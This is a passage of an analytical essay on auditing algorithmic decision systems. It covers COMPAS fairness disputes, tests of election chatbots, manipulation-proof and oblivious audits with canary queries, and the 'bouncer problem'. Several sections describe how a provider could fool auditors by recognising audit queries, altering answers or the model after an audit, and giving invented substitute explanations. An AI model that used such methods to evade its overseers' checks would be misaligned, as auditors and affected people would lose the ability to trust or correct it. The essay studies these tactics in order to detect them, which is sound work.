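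*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica tested the scores from outside. Its reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were awaiting trial and matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records. They had at least two years of later history for 7,214 people. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated scores of 5 to 10, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as "higher risk".

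| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows, which show that the program wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk far more often than black defendants. Northpointe relied on the last row, which shows that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to prove right for both races. The company argued that the unequal errors were a natural consequence of applying an unbiased rule to groups with different distributions of scores.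 In its reply, ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

The figures cannot satisfy both sides. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of its higher-risk ratings that prove right, and c the share of its reoffenders whom the program rates as higher risk. Then the share of its non-reoffenders who get a higher-risk rating is

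p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c.

The first factor is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If v and c were the same for both groups, black defendants who did not reoffend would still get a higher-risk rating about 1.6 times as often as white defendants who did not reoffend, unless the ratings were always right. Hardt and colleagues mention a more general result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, also from 2016. Collecting another 7,000 cases would not end this part of the dispute, because the two sides used the same counts but disagreed about which of them should be equal.

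Better records could settle other points. Northpointe objected to counting medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, with black non-reoffenders three times as likely as white ones to be rated high. ProPublica had also estimated that 3.75% of its matches between people and records were wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important error in the data sets ProPublica had built to study reoffending within two years. Anyone with the original records can look for such mistakes and correct them.

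Even accurate arrest records can differ from the crimes people committed. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. ProPublica quotes researchers who raised this possibility about another risk score. Detention also leaves a gap in the data, as refused loans do. When a judge jails someone because of a high score, nobody learns what that person would have done if free. ProPublica excluded time in custody from one of its analyses, which avoids counting jailed people as law-abiding but does not show how they would have behaved.

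### Did the scores depend on race?

ProPublica also used regression to test whether race affected the scores themselves. After allowing for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, it found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) disputed this by trying to reconstruct part of the formula.

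Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives an equation for the violence score that is linear in age, and Rudin and colleagues understood the general score to be linear in age too. The researchers looked for the lowest score at each age. Someone first arrested at their current age, with no other risk factors, should have the lowest possible score for that age. The lowest scores should therefore show the effect of age alone, and they would lie on a straight line if the formula were linear. They lay on a bent line instead. In the preprint of the same title (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), the estimated general score falls by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

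The bend in the age effect matters because the black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants. A regression that gets the shape of the age effect wrong can attribute to race a difference that comes from age. ProPublica's published model sorts people into three age bands, so the preprint's description of it as assuming a straight line is not quite right. A modified form of the objection still holds, because the model treats defendants aged 26 and 44 as if they were the same age.

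Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict what remained from criminal history, with and without race. The models without race did nearly as well as those with it, since adding race lowered the typical error only from 0.533 to 0.524 with one method and from 0.520 to 0.506 with another. Unequal error rates do not show that a program uses race either, because a rule that uses only age can produce them. Rudin and colleagues showed that predicting a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under wrongly flags black defendants more often than white ones, by about 10 percentage points.

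Rudin and colleagues concluded that race need not affect the scores except through a person's age and criminal record. Their evidence supports this claim, but not the stronger one that the scores do not depend on race. None of their models explained the remaining scores well, and they had no answers to the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and drug use. One item asks how hard it is for the person to find a job paying above minimum wage, and the answers could easily correlate with race. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the program's designers could verify their hypotheses.

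More scores of the same kind would not have ruled out either explanation. The completed questionnaires would have helped, and so would permission to run the program on invented ones. An answer from the company did advance the analysis. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), a rejoinder to their commentators, Rudin and colleagues report Northpointe's reply that the equation in its guide was only an informal description and that the program counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they repeated the work with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between criminal history and the scores.

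### When effects are enough

A defender of premise 1 can answer that much of this does not matter. A regulator enforcing a five-point limit on the approval gap needs only the two approval rates, not an explanation of how the software works. Someone who pays more than her neighbour for the same eggs loses money whatever the reason. In Broward County, black defendants who were not arrested again got higher-risk ratings nearly twice as often as their white counterparts, whether the cause was race, age or policing. Some legal rules depend on such effects. Hardt and colleagues similarly defend oblivious tests because going beyond them requires subjective interpretation or causal assumptions about particular inputs. They add that a lender required to meet equalized odds gains a reason to collect better data about the group it predicts badly.

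This is a good answer for effects that somebody has measured in a population that has not changed since, but it is a much weaker basis for forecasts. If well-paid people start moving to the south of the city, the lender that uses income will approve them while the lender that uses postcodes will refuse them, and nobody could predict this difference from last year's identical records. Anyone who wants to remove an unfair effect also needs to know where it comes from, as the profiling and wealth situations show. Somebody also has to choose which effect to measure, and Hartmann and colleagues caution that a model can satisfy the chosen fairness metric and still cause substantial harm that the metric does not capture.

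Knowing how a system affects groups is least useful to a person who wants to challenge one decision. Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal histories and very low scores, including a man with 40 prior charges, among them armed robbery, to whom the program gave the lowest possible violence score. The researchers could not establish whether a clerk had mistyped his record, the program had left part of it out, or there was no error. In another case, a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He later found the mistake but could not get the decision changed, because he had no way to show that the mistake had affected his score.

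## When the tested system is not the one people face

Outputs are evidence about the system that produced them, and premise 1 depends on the assumption that the same system decides about everyone else. An auditor can be wrong about this even if nobody tried to mislead her.

### Updates, personalisation and developer interfaces

Suppose a regulator tests the lender's software in March, and in April the lender retrains it on another year of loans. The March results are still accurate for the old version, but the retrained version now assesses applicants. Online services can also change during a study. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice. They also cite research showing that the data TikTok supplies to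 researchers did not match what users experienced.

Repeated tests can reveal a change without revealing its cause. For *AI and Elections*, the American non-profit States United put voters' questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI in two rounds. In September and October 2025 it collected 497 responses about six states, and the two platforms had error rates of 6.9% and 8.2%. In January and February 2026 it collected 402 responses about three of those states and found an error rate of 0%. If each response had still had a 7% chance of being wrong, the odds against finding no errors would have been more than a billion to one. The companies may have improved their products, but the second round also left out North Carolina, Nevada and Wisconsin, which may have accounted for most of the earlier errors.

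Personalisation poses a different problem, because there may be no single system to test. In its second round, States United used a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and Google's AI through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. In all three conditions, the platforms did not consistently send voters to authoritative sources. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu describes a larger project on the same subject led by Adam Berinsky and two colleagues, who thought it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. If answers do depend on the user, an auditor with a blank account learns only what people with blank accounts get, so she needs a sample of users as well as a sample of questions. The Instacart researchers used volunteers to assemble a sample of users.

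Chatbots also come in more than one version. Companies sell access to their models through a developer interface, which lets other firms' programs send requests directly. Researchers like it because a script can submit thousands of questions overnight. But the app that most people use may add instructions, filters and tools that the developer interface leaves switched off. One such tool, web search, is important for questions about elections. Anthropic explains that its chatbot, Claude, was trained on a fixed set of data that doesn't cover later developments, such as new candidates, but that it can look them up when web search is on. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the company ran more than 600 prompts to check whether election questions triggered a search. An auditor who asks the same questions with search switched off is testing a different system from the one people use with search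 on.

### Seven chatbots on how to vote

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, November 2026) describes such a dispute over a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. The testers found that 14% of the answers about voting logistics they collected in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test had used the developer interface. The non-profit said it had got comparable results on the web interface.

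Anthropic's objection is a plausible explanation, but it does not show that people using the web version got better answers. The testers' reply is more useful because it rests on a measurement of the product voters use. The strength of this evidence depends on how many questions they asked there. If they had asked 30 and Claude had got 10 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 16% to 50%. That would be good evidence that the problem was not confined to the developer interface, but the test could easily have missed a 10-point difference between the two versions. Asking both versions the same questions at the same time would give a more precise comparison, for the same reason that paired loan applications do.

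The other figures also went out of date quickly. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), by 20 October ChatGPT was drawing on voting information that Democracy Works compiles with state and local election officials. An error rate for all of October may therefore mix answers from before and after that change. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. If so, the one-in-four figure describes a version of Copilot that was no longer available to voters when the figure was published.

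A similar dispute arose in 2024, when Meta dismissed a test of election answers as "meaningless" because the testers had used developer interfaces, which did not mirror what people typically see (Associated Press, 2024). For Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, testers then put six questions to each of four free consumer chatbots. They chose questions that the companies' models had already got wrong and that the testers had already shown to the companies. ChatGPT and Claude still failed to direct voters as their makers' policies promised. These failures were hard to excuse because the companies had seen the questions, though for the same reason good answers would have proved little about how the chatbots handled other questions.

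Twenty-four answers are very few. An auditor can collect many more through the developer interface, but they may not match what people see in the consumer product, where collecting answers is slow. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* argues that access to developer interfaces alone does not allow fully realistic investigations. A sensible compromise is to run the large test through the developer interface and repeat a random sample of it by hand in the app. If the two sets of answers agree, the auditor has some reason to trust the larger one.

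### What an audit still guarantees

In the cases so far, nobody meant to deceive the auditor. But a provider may have a stake in the result and may know which queries come from the auditor. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library, which in their view had given Japanese regulators a false impression of compliance. An auditor who cannot rule out such conduct needs to know what her evidence would guarantee even if it occurred.

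Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, gave this question a precise form. They suppose that the provider answers honestly during the audit but may change its model afterwards. The new model must give the same answers as before to every query in the audit, since the auditor could otherwise expose the change by asking again. An estimate is manipulation-proof if it stays accurate for every model that meets this condition. Let S be the set of audited cases, h* the model that answered, H the set of models that the provider might use, μ(h) the approval gap of model h, and μ̂ the auditor's estimate. The estimate is manipulation-proof to within ε if

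|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every h in H such that h(x) = h*(x) for all x in S.

In a hypothetical city, 500 men and 500 women might apply for a loan. An auditor submits the applications of 50 men and 50 women, and the lender approves 30 from each group, so she estimates a gap of zero in approval rates. The table gives the extreme results consistent with all 100 decisions.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
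| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the audit | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | None |
| Later, most favourable to men | 480 of 500 (96%) | 30 of 500 (6%) | Men ahead by 90 points |
| Later, most favourable to women | 30 of 500 (6%) | 480 of 500 (96%) | Women ahead by 90 points |

The earlier statistics, where samples gave useful estimates of an approval gap, depend on an assumption that may not hold here. For these figures, the usual 95% interval is zero plus or minus 19 points, which is much narrower than 90, but it assumes that the other 900 decisions don't depend on which 100 the auditor drew. That is true of the software running when she drew her random sample, but it may not be true of software the lender installs later, when it knows which cases she examined.

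Cleverer queries may not help. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, gave the proof mentioned earlier that none beat random sampling when the provider's models are flexible enough. The theorem assumes that the models can fit any data, meaning that for every possible list of answers some available model produces it. The distance between the lowest and highest gaps consistent with the audit is then exactly

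2 − (share of men audited + share of women audited).

In the example this is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8, or 180 points, the distance from 90 points in the women's favour to 90 in the men's. The formula doesn't depend on which men and women the auditor picked or how she picked them. When any combination of answers is possible, the decision about one applicant gives no information about the next, so each query determines only one decision. A random sample with the same number of men and women therefore does as well as any other choice. To guarantee that the gap stays within five points of zero, the auditor would have to examine 475 people of each sex, or 95% of the city.

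The result depends heavily on the words "any data". Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone above some income and refuses everyone below it, and that the form allows 1,000 levels of income. She can ask about the middle level, then about the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. She finds the threshold in ten queries, and it determines every decision, so the guarantee holds as long as the lender keeps to some form of that threshold rule. Yan and Zhang describe a similar advantage for linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off. Under favourable conditions, halving the permitted error takes a fixed number of extra queries, whereas with random sampling it quadruples the number needed.

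The auditor can use this advantage only if she knows what type of model the provider has, which in this framework she learns from the provider. Otherwise, as far as she can tell, any list of answers is possible, and the theorem applies in full. Yan and Zhang found a procedure that needs the fewest queries in the worst case, but working out which queries to send is computationally intractable.

Real models lie between a single threshold and a model that can fit anything. Godinot and colleagues tried linear models, simple neural networks and two types of decision tree on three data sets, auditing a random tenth of each. On the two larger data sets, the gap could change very little after the audit when the model was simple. On the income data, it could still change across nearly its full range when the model was flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. The effect was much weaker on the COMPAS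 data, where none of the models could fit arbitrary labels well. A lender that uses a short table of points is therefore easier to certify than one with a large flexible model, even if both give the same answers in the audit.

### How much a limited budget can secure

*Fairness Auditing* analyses how much protection a fixed number of queries can give. Suppose the lender in the example approves 60% of men and 60% of women. A gap in favour of men can grow only if the lender approves some of the 200 men it refused or refuses some of the 300 women it approved. Changing any one of these 500 decisions widens the gap by 0.2 percentage points. If the auditor used all 100 queries on these people, the lender could still change the other 400 decisions and widen the gap to 80 points. The paper proves that no choice of 100 queries can lower this figure.

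The 80-point bound depends on a sample of refused men and approved women. Such a sample would make the lender look extremely biased against men, so it would be useless for estimating the current gap. It would also tighten the bound in only one direction, since the gap in favour of women could now reach 100 points instead of 90, leaving the full range at 180. If the auditor insists on a sample that is balanced and accurate, half of her queries go to people whose decisions could not have widened the gap in men's favour anyway, and the bound returns to 90 points.

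These figures are the worst cases that the answers leave possible, and they are poor forecasts. A lender that approved nearly every man and almost no women would lose many good customers and take on many bad ones. *Fairness Auditing* searched for the most biased logistic regressions and neural networks that still agreed with an audit, and the gaps it found were consistently below the theoretical bounds. A regulator deciding whether last year's software broke the law can therefore set the worst case aside, but one issuing a certificate for next year can do so only if she has some other reason to think the software will stay the same.

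### Evidence the provider cannot anticipate

In a 2025 result summarised by Godinot and colleagues, Garcia Bourrée and co-workers showed that an auditor with prior knowledge of the right answers can detect manipulation, as long as the provider does not know exactly what she knows. For instance, a regulator might hold records of which past borrowers repaid and expect any competent lending model to agree with most of them. If the answers departed from the records far more often than an accurate model's should, she would have reason to investigate. *Fairness Auditing* adds that public knowledge does not give this protection. A standard benchmark that anyone can download is therefore a poor choice for an adversarial audit.

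Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious audit", which keeps the auditor's queries secret from the provider. The auditor and provider first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers by sending a cryptographic digest, a short code that would expose any later change. The auditor then fetches the answers to a random subset using private information retrieval, a technique for reading database entries without the owner learning which ones were read. In their measurements, fetching an entry from a 128-megabyte database took about 28 milliseconds. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, so the method doesn't expose more of the provider's model.

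Secrecy matters because a few false answers can hide a small gap. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, each answer moves the measured gap by half a point. To catch false answers, the auditor includes some verification queries, also called canaries, whose correct answers she already has from independent labelling or from the provider's public service. Godinot and colleagues put the probability of detecting manipulation at

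1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

An audit has n queries, and the provider has altered the answers to m of them. The auditor has k canaries, and q is the probability that a canary in the audit set remains indistinguishable to the provider. If q is 1, each canary has a probability of m/n of landing on an altered answer. In general, that probability is qm/n, so the probability that all k canaries miss is (1 − qm/n)^k, and the probability that at least one lands on an altered answer is 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

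With n = 1,000, m = 50 and q = 1, ten canaries detect the manipulation with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Forty canaries raise this to about 87%. If the provider could recognise half of the forty (q = 0.5), the probability would drop to 64%, and if it could recognise all of them, to zero. Canaries are expensive when they need independent labels, so the auditor has to choose between buying more and disguising those she has.

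In an oblivious audit, a dishonest provider would have to give more false answers, because the provider has to cover the whole candidate set. Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for a model they trained on ProPublica's COMPAS data, which had an approval gap of 16.4 points between racial groups. If the provider tried to hide half of that gap, 50 canaries would expose the manipulation 68% of the time in an ordinary audit and 90% of the time in an oblivious one. For a model that classified online comments, with a gap of only 0.8 points between language groups, the figures were 1.5% and 2.8%. Even with secret queries, manipulation is hardest to detect when the gap or the minority group is small.

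The improvement from 68% to 90% is less secure than it looks, because the theorem behind it shows that a certain number of false answers is enough to pass with high probability, but not that fewer would fail. The candidate set must also resemble the cases the system handles in practice, since the audit guarantees nothing about cases outside that set.

A wrong answer to a canary can have an innocent cause. If the auditor took the correct answers from the public service last month, an ordinary update since then could produce a mismatch. A chatbot that words its answers differently each time could also produce one. The auditor should repeat the query on the public service before accusing anyone of deceit.

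### Testing without notice

Auditors can avoid many of these measures if the provider does not know about the audit. Volunteers who use their own accounts receive what ordinary users receive, including any personalisation. The Instacart study worked this way, and its results are hard to dismiss as a product of the testing method. The drawback is wasted effort, since more than half of that study's participants sent in submissions that the researchers could not use. The approach also suits some systems better than others. Anyone can ask a chatbot about polling stations, but a lender that checks identities and credit records will reject invented applicants before its software scores them.

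The pooled method in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* also assumes that the provider cannot tell audit queries from regular traffic, because hospitals, employers and civil-society groups send them from their own files. Using these files makes the queries more realistic, but it is harder for the auditors to trust one another, since some of them may be the provider's employees or contractors. The method's defence against invented reports assumes that dishonest participants do not coordinate, which seems optimistic if they work for the same company.

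Repeating the check addresses the weakness that Yan and Zhang identified, which is that a system can change after the audit. Suppose the lender in the city of 1,000 people never learned which 100 cases the auditor had examined, and later changed 50 decisions, enough to move the gap by as much as 10 points. If the auditor resubmitted all 100 applications, she would notice at least one changed answer more than 99% of the time. If the lender had known the 100 cases, it could have left those decisions alone, and she would have found no changes. A second audit should therefore include a fresh random sample, which also measures the new gap directly. But changed answers show only that the system has changed, and lenders have legitimate reasons to update their software.

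A law could forbid providers to treat auditors differently from everyone else. This would increase the penalty for providers who are caught, but someone would still have to detect the violation. Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in official tests but polluted far more on the road. This was already illegal, and it was discovered only after researchers measured emissions in ordinary driving. Such a law works best alongside unannounced tests, because a 40% chance of detection can deter a company if the penalty is large enough. Cryptographic proof that the declared model made each decision would reduce the need for detection, though it requires the provider's cooperation.

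Treating testers like other customers would not have resolved the dispute over Claude's election answers. As far as anyone has reported, Anthropic already gave the testers what any other customer of the developer interface would have got. A law meant to address such disputes would instead have to require something like notice of updates or a way for auditors to run large numbers of tests on the consumer product.

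## Whether inferring behaviour counts as transparency

Suppose an auditor has overcome these difficulties. She has enough outputs from the software the lender uses on real applicants, and she can accurately describe how it treats them. Under Premise 2, this knowledge makes the system transparent. But "transparent" has several meanings, and the premise is much more plausible for some than for others.

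### Disclosure, inference, explanation and observability

Disclosure means the provider releases information about its system, such as its rules, source code, training data or test results. Only the provider has to act, and it can disclose everything even if nobody understands what it released. For example, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish assessments of the risks they create and reports by outside auditors. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe these documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their publication, Tech Policy Press, built an AI research tool to help people search them.

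Inference means that outsiders work out how a system behaves from its outputs. They have to collect the evidence and reason correctly from it, while the provider only has to keep the system running. Their conclusions can vary in precision and certainty.

To explain a decision, someone who knows what led to it, usually the provider, has to tell the affected person truthfully and in terms she can understand. Explaining a decision differs from justifying it, which means arguing that it was right. "We refused you because of your postcode" could be an accurate explanation but a poor justification.

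In *Towards platform observability*, Rieder and Hofmann (2020) use "observability" to mean the conditions that let outsiders keep studying what a platform does. The provider has to keep some form of access open, usually because a law requires it, and outsiders need the skills and money to use it. Observability differs from inference because a platform can be observable before anyone has studied it.

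People can infer a system's behaviour without receiving an explanation of its decisions, and the reverse is also possible. The consumer group that measured the lender's approval gap relied on inference alone. An applicant whose refusal letter truthfully says "debts too high" has an explanation but does not know about the approval gap.

### Knowing about a party that conceals everything

If transparency means that outsiders can know what they need to know, it should not matter how they come to know it. A regulator who needs to check a five-point limit on the approval gap, and has measured the gap well, knows as much about it as she would if the lender had told her. She may be better off, because she does not have to trust the lender. Rieder and Hofmann mention that the city of Amsterdam began scraping data from Airbnb in 2017, partly to check whether landlords were obeying its rules on short-term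 rentals. (Scraping means using software to collect what a website shows its users.)

Outside evidence is often only partly independent of the provider. In another of Rieder and Hofmann's examples, David Kriesel used data from the German railway's timetable interface to analyse train delays and challenge the railway's official figures. The railway supplied that data too. Still, an analyst with detailed records can choose what to count, and a company would have to falsify many records to protect a false summary.

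One objection to counting inference as transparency is that outsiders can learn a lot about a party that is trying to hide everything. Suppose a journalist keeps seeing the cars of two companies' directors outside the same law firm and works out that the companies plan to merge. Few people would call the companies transparent. Likewise, a lender that publishes nothing and answers no questions does not become transparent when researchers manage to measure its approval gap.

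A defender of premise 2 can reply that the premise is about the software, which can be transparent even if its owner is secretive. This reply is reasonable, but it makes premise 3 harder to defend, because the lender has still not explained anything.

Another objection is that inference holds only for the period observed. The provider can later change the system or stop people from observing it. Researchers at New York University built Ad Observer, a tool that relied on browser plugins and scraping to study how advertisers target people on Facebook. In 2020 Facebook sent them a cease and desist letter, which, according to Rieder and Hofmann, endangered the whole project. Disclosed information also goes out of date, but a provider with a continuing duty to disclose has to announce new versions, which outside observers would otherwise have to discover themselves.

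For a refused applicant, the most important objection is that outputs do not include the lender's reasons. Queries can show whether paying off a debt would help her, but not why the lender thinks a debt like hers should count against her. The disagreement about premise 2 is therefore mostly about what outsiders need to know.

### A secret rule, a published model and a lottery

In a hypothetical city, the parking office uses software to decide who gets a permit. The application form has three questions with ten possible answers each, so there are 1,000 ways to complete it, and identical applications always get the same decision. The office keeps the rule secret, but a residents' group submits all 1,000 possible applications and records the decisions.

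The group can now predict every decision. It can also tell a refused resident exactly which changes would have got her a permit, which is a large part of what people want from an explanation. It does not know whether the software adds up points or looks up the answer in a list, but that hardly matters to anyone who only wants to know who gets a permit. It also does not know why the office chose this rule, which matters a great deal if the results show that the software refuses everybody over 70. The software's behaviour is transparent to the group, at least until the office changes the rule, but the reasons for the office's policy are not.

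In the opposite case, the lender publishes every weight of a large neural network that nobody can interpret. An applicant who reads these millions of numbers will not learn whether she would be refused. Publication is still useful, because anyone can run a copy of the network and query it as often as they like, and the lender cannot recognise the test. A computer that processed a million applications a second would get through the lender's 1.6 billion possible applications in about 27 minutes. Two more fields with 100 possible values each would raise this to about six months, and observers would have to go back to sampling.

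People would therefore learn about the published model mainly by inference, which disclosure has made much easier. They would also need some assurance that the lender uses the published network for real applicants.

Inference and explanation both work poorly on a fair lottery. Suppose a school draws names at random to fill 60 places from 300 applicants. Every possible list of 60 pupils is equally likely, so no list is evidence of cheating merely because it looks odd. A school governor's daughter would get a place in one fair draw out of five. A long record is more informative. If one governor's child applied each year for ten years and all ten got places, the chance of this in fair draws would be 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. The results can therefore expose crude and repeated cheating, but a single rigged draw is almost impossible to detect from the list of winners.

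An unsuccessful applicant in a school lottery cannot get much of an explanation. "We did not draw your name" is true and complete, but there is no reason why she lost and her neighbour won. The lottery still seems transparent if the school draws the names from a drum in front of all the parents, so a transparent decision does not seem to need a reason specific to the person. The parents need to know the procedure in advance and be able to check that the school followed it. When a computer makes the draw, they need evidence about the procedure itself, which the list of winners does not contain.

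Premise 2 is plausible in the parking case but not in the lottery. Knowing the outputs is enough when people care about which cases get which answers, but not when they care about how those answers were reached.

### The bouncer problem

If outputs do not include reasons, the provider could be required to state one with every decision, but a single stated reason may be very weak evidence. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) show why in *The Bouncer Problem*, which compares the provider to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but gives them a different reason. If he blames a man's white shoes, the man can check that his shoes are white, but not whether the bouncer refuses everyone who wears white shoes.

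The mathematical version divides an applicant's data x into two parts. The legitimate features, x_l, might include income and debts. The discriminatory features, x_d, are those that the provider does not want to admit using, such as age or sex. A decision rule C is legitimate if changing the discriminatory features never changes its answer:

C(x_l, x_d) = C(x_l, x_d′) for every x_l, x_d and x_d′.

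A dishonest lender can get around a duty to explain in three steps.

1. It computes the real decision, y = C(x), using all the data, including the applicant's age.
2. It invents a substitute rule, C′, that ignores age and gives the same answer for this applicant, so that C′(x_l) = y.
3. It sends her the decision y with an explanation of C′.

Le Merrer and Trédan call this a public relations attack. Half of all possible yes-or-no rules on the legitimate features would work as substitutes, because every rule has an opposite that reverses all its answers, and exactly one of the two gives the required answer for this applicant. Many would sound absurd, such as a rule that refuses only this person, but Le Merrer and Trédan also give a method for producing plausible ones. It takes a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of questions, and removes the questions about discriminatory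 features while keeping the applicant on the same path.

Suppose the lender refuses a 62-year-old because of her age but tells her in a letter that it refuses anyone with debts above 10,000. She owes 12,000, so the letter is consistent with everything she knows. An honest lender with that rule would have sent the same letter, and she cannot tell from this letter alone which kind of lender she is dealing with.

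Comparing applicants can expose the lie, because the reasons the lender gives different people cannot contradict each other. If it approved a 45-year-old whose form was otherwise the same, including the debts of 12,000, it does not refuse everyone with debts above 10,000. Le Merrer and Trédan call two applications with the same legitimate features but different decisions an incoherent pair. They prove that a rule that uses discriminatory features always has at least one such pair and that a legitimate rule has none. If the software is consistent, a single pair therefore proves that the rule uses discriminatory features, as long as both applications match on every legitimate feature.

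Failing to find a pair proves much less than finding one. Le Merrer and Trédan used a German data set of 1,000 bank customers to test how hard the search is. They trained 30 small neural networks to classify customers as good or bad credit risks, and treated employment, sex/marital status, age, and being a foreigner as the discriminatory features. They then gave each of 50 customers the discriminatory features of the other 49 in turn. Swapping all four features changed the decision in 4.25% of cases on average, and swapping only sex/marital status did so in 0.27%.

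An observer who swaps all four features would need about 107 independent tests for a 99% chance of finding an incoherent pair, by the same calculation as for canaries. Swapping only sex and marital status would take about 1,700 tests. The paper gives 160 and 2,555 for a 99% chance, but those are the numbers for 99.9%. A provider could make this testing harder by limiting queries or blocking people who send too many.

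The experiment probably makes detection look harder than it would be with a lender that relied heavily on age. The networks were ordinary credit models, and such a lender would produce incoherent pairs more often. Some swaps must also have tested nothing, because they gave customers the sex and marital status they already had.

In other ways the method overestimates what an observer can infer. It misses discrimination that occurs through a feature treated as legitimate, such as a postcode. It also assumes that an explanation states a general rule. A lender that told an applicant "your debts were too high" could say it meant too high for her income, and approving a richer person with the same debts would not contradict that. Specific reasons are easier to check than vague ones, so a duty to explain is more useful when outsiders can also compare decisions.

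### The step from seeing to knowing

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford argue against equating seeing with knowing by listing ten limitations of transparency. Transparency can have no effect on powerful organisations, harm the people it exposes, and hide important facts among unimportant ones. It can suggest a false choice between complete secrecy and complete openness, and leave the work of oversight to individuals. It does not necessarily create trust, and professionals may restrict it to protect their expertise. People may see a system without understanding it, even its makers may not understand the technology, and what people learn may go out of date.

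The point about power also applies to outputs, because exposing them works on organisations that are vulnerable to shame. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, which trade in personal information, as an industry that has so far withstood calls for openness. Exposure worked on Instacart, which depends on shoppers who can go elsewhere and was also under pressure from members of Congress. A firm that sells risk scores to courts has less to fear from the people it scores.

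Ananny and Crawford distinguish between hiding information by accident and hiding it deliberately. An organisation might hide information deliberately by answering a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper, knowing that nobody will find the damaging page. Large collections of outputs can be hard to use even if nobody intended it. The Digital Services Act requires platforms that remove or restrict a post to give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy to a public database. By early 2024 the database held over 4 billion statements (Leerssen, 2024, *Outside the Black Box*), which would take about 127 years to read at one a second.

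A computer can count the statements, but they leave out the posts themselves, so a researcher can learn how often a platform said it had found hate speech but cannot judge whether it was right. Leerssen suggests that privacy may be an important reason for omitting the posts, and argues that the database could safely identify some less sensitive content.

The distinction between seeing and understanding gives more support to using outputs. Ananny and Crawford draw on education research suggesting that people learn about complex systems by interacting with them, not merely by looking at their parts. An auditor learns this way by raising the income on a loan application until a refusal becomes an approval, whereas reading the lender's source code or a spreadsheet of its past decisions is only looking.

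Ananny and Crawford's main example of a technical limit on transparency also favours observing outputs. Google's photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. The labels revealed a serious fault, but engineers with complete access to such image-recognition systems could not say precisely where the problems arose. Outputs have no advantage over internal access when a system changes over time. Ananny and Crawford point out that even the source code, training data and test data together give only a snapshot of a system that keeps learning.

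Most of these limitations apply at least as much to disclosing a system's inner workings as to inferring its behaviour, since Ananny and Crawford were mainly criticising the demand to look inside the black box. They recommend looking instead across the whole arrangement of people, organisations, data and code. Their list shows how transparency can fail but not how often, so it is better evidence against relying on transparency alone than against trying to achieve it. For premise 2, it shows that an observer can have many outputs and still not know what she needs to know.

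### Keeping a platform open to study

Rieder and Hofmann accept much of this criticism and ask how people could keep learning about a platform. They describe transparency as a state that either exists or does not, and think this idea suits large platforms poorly. YouTube, for instance, uses one model to select hundreds of candidate videos and another to rank them, and both respond to what billions of users do. Rieder and Hofmann conclude that platform companies are not fully aware of what is happening in their own systems. A company may therefore have no finished set of facts to disclose.

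Rieder and Hofmann propose three principles. The first is to ask wider questions than whether an algorithm is biased, such as what Airbnb does to a city's housing, and to judge the answers by the public interest. The second is to observe platforms continuously, because a periodic inspection captures only one moment. The third is to build the capacity to interpret what people observe, which requires lasting institutions, money and expertise as well as data. They also complain that companies refuse to release the data that independent studies need, then cite the lack of such studies as evidence that the companies do no harm.

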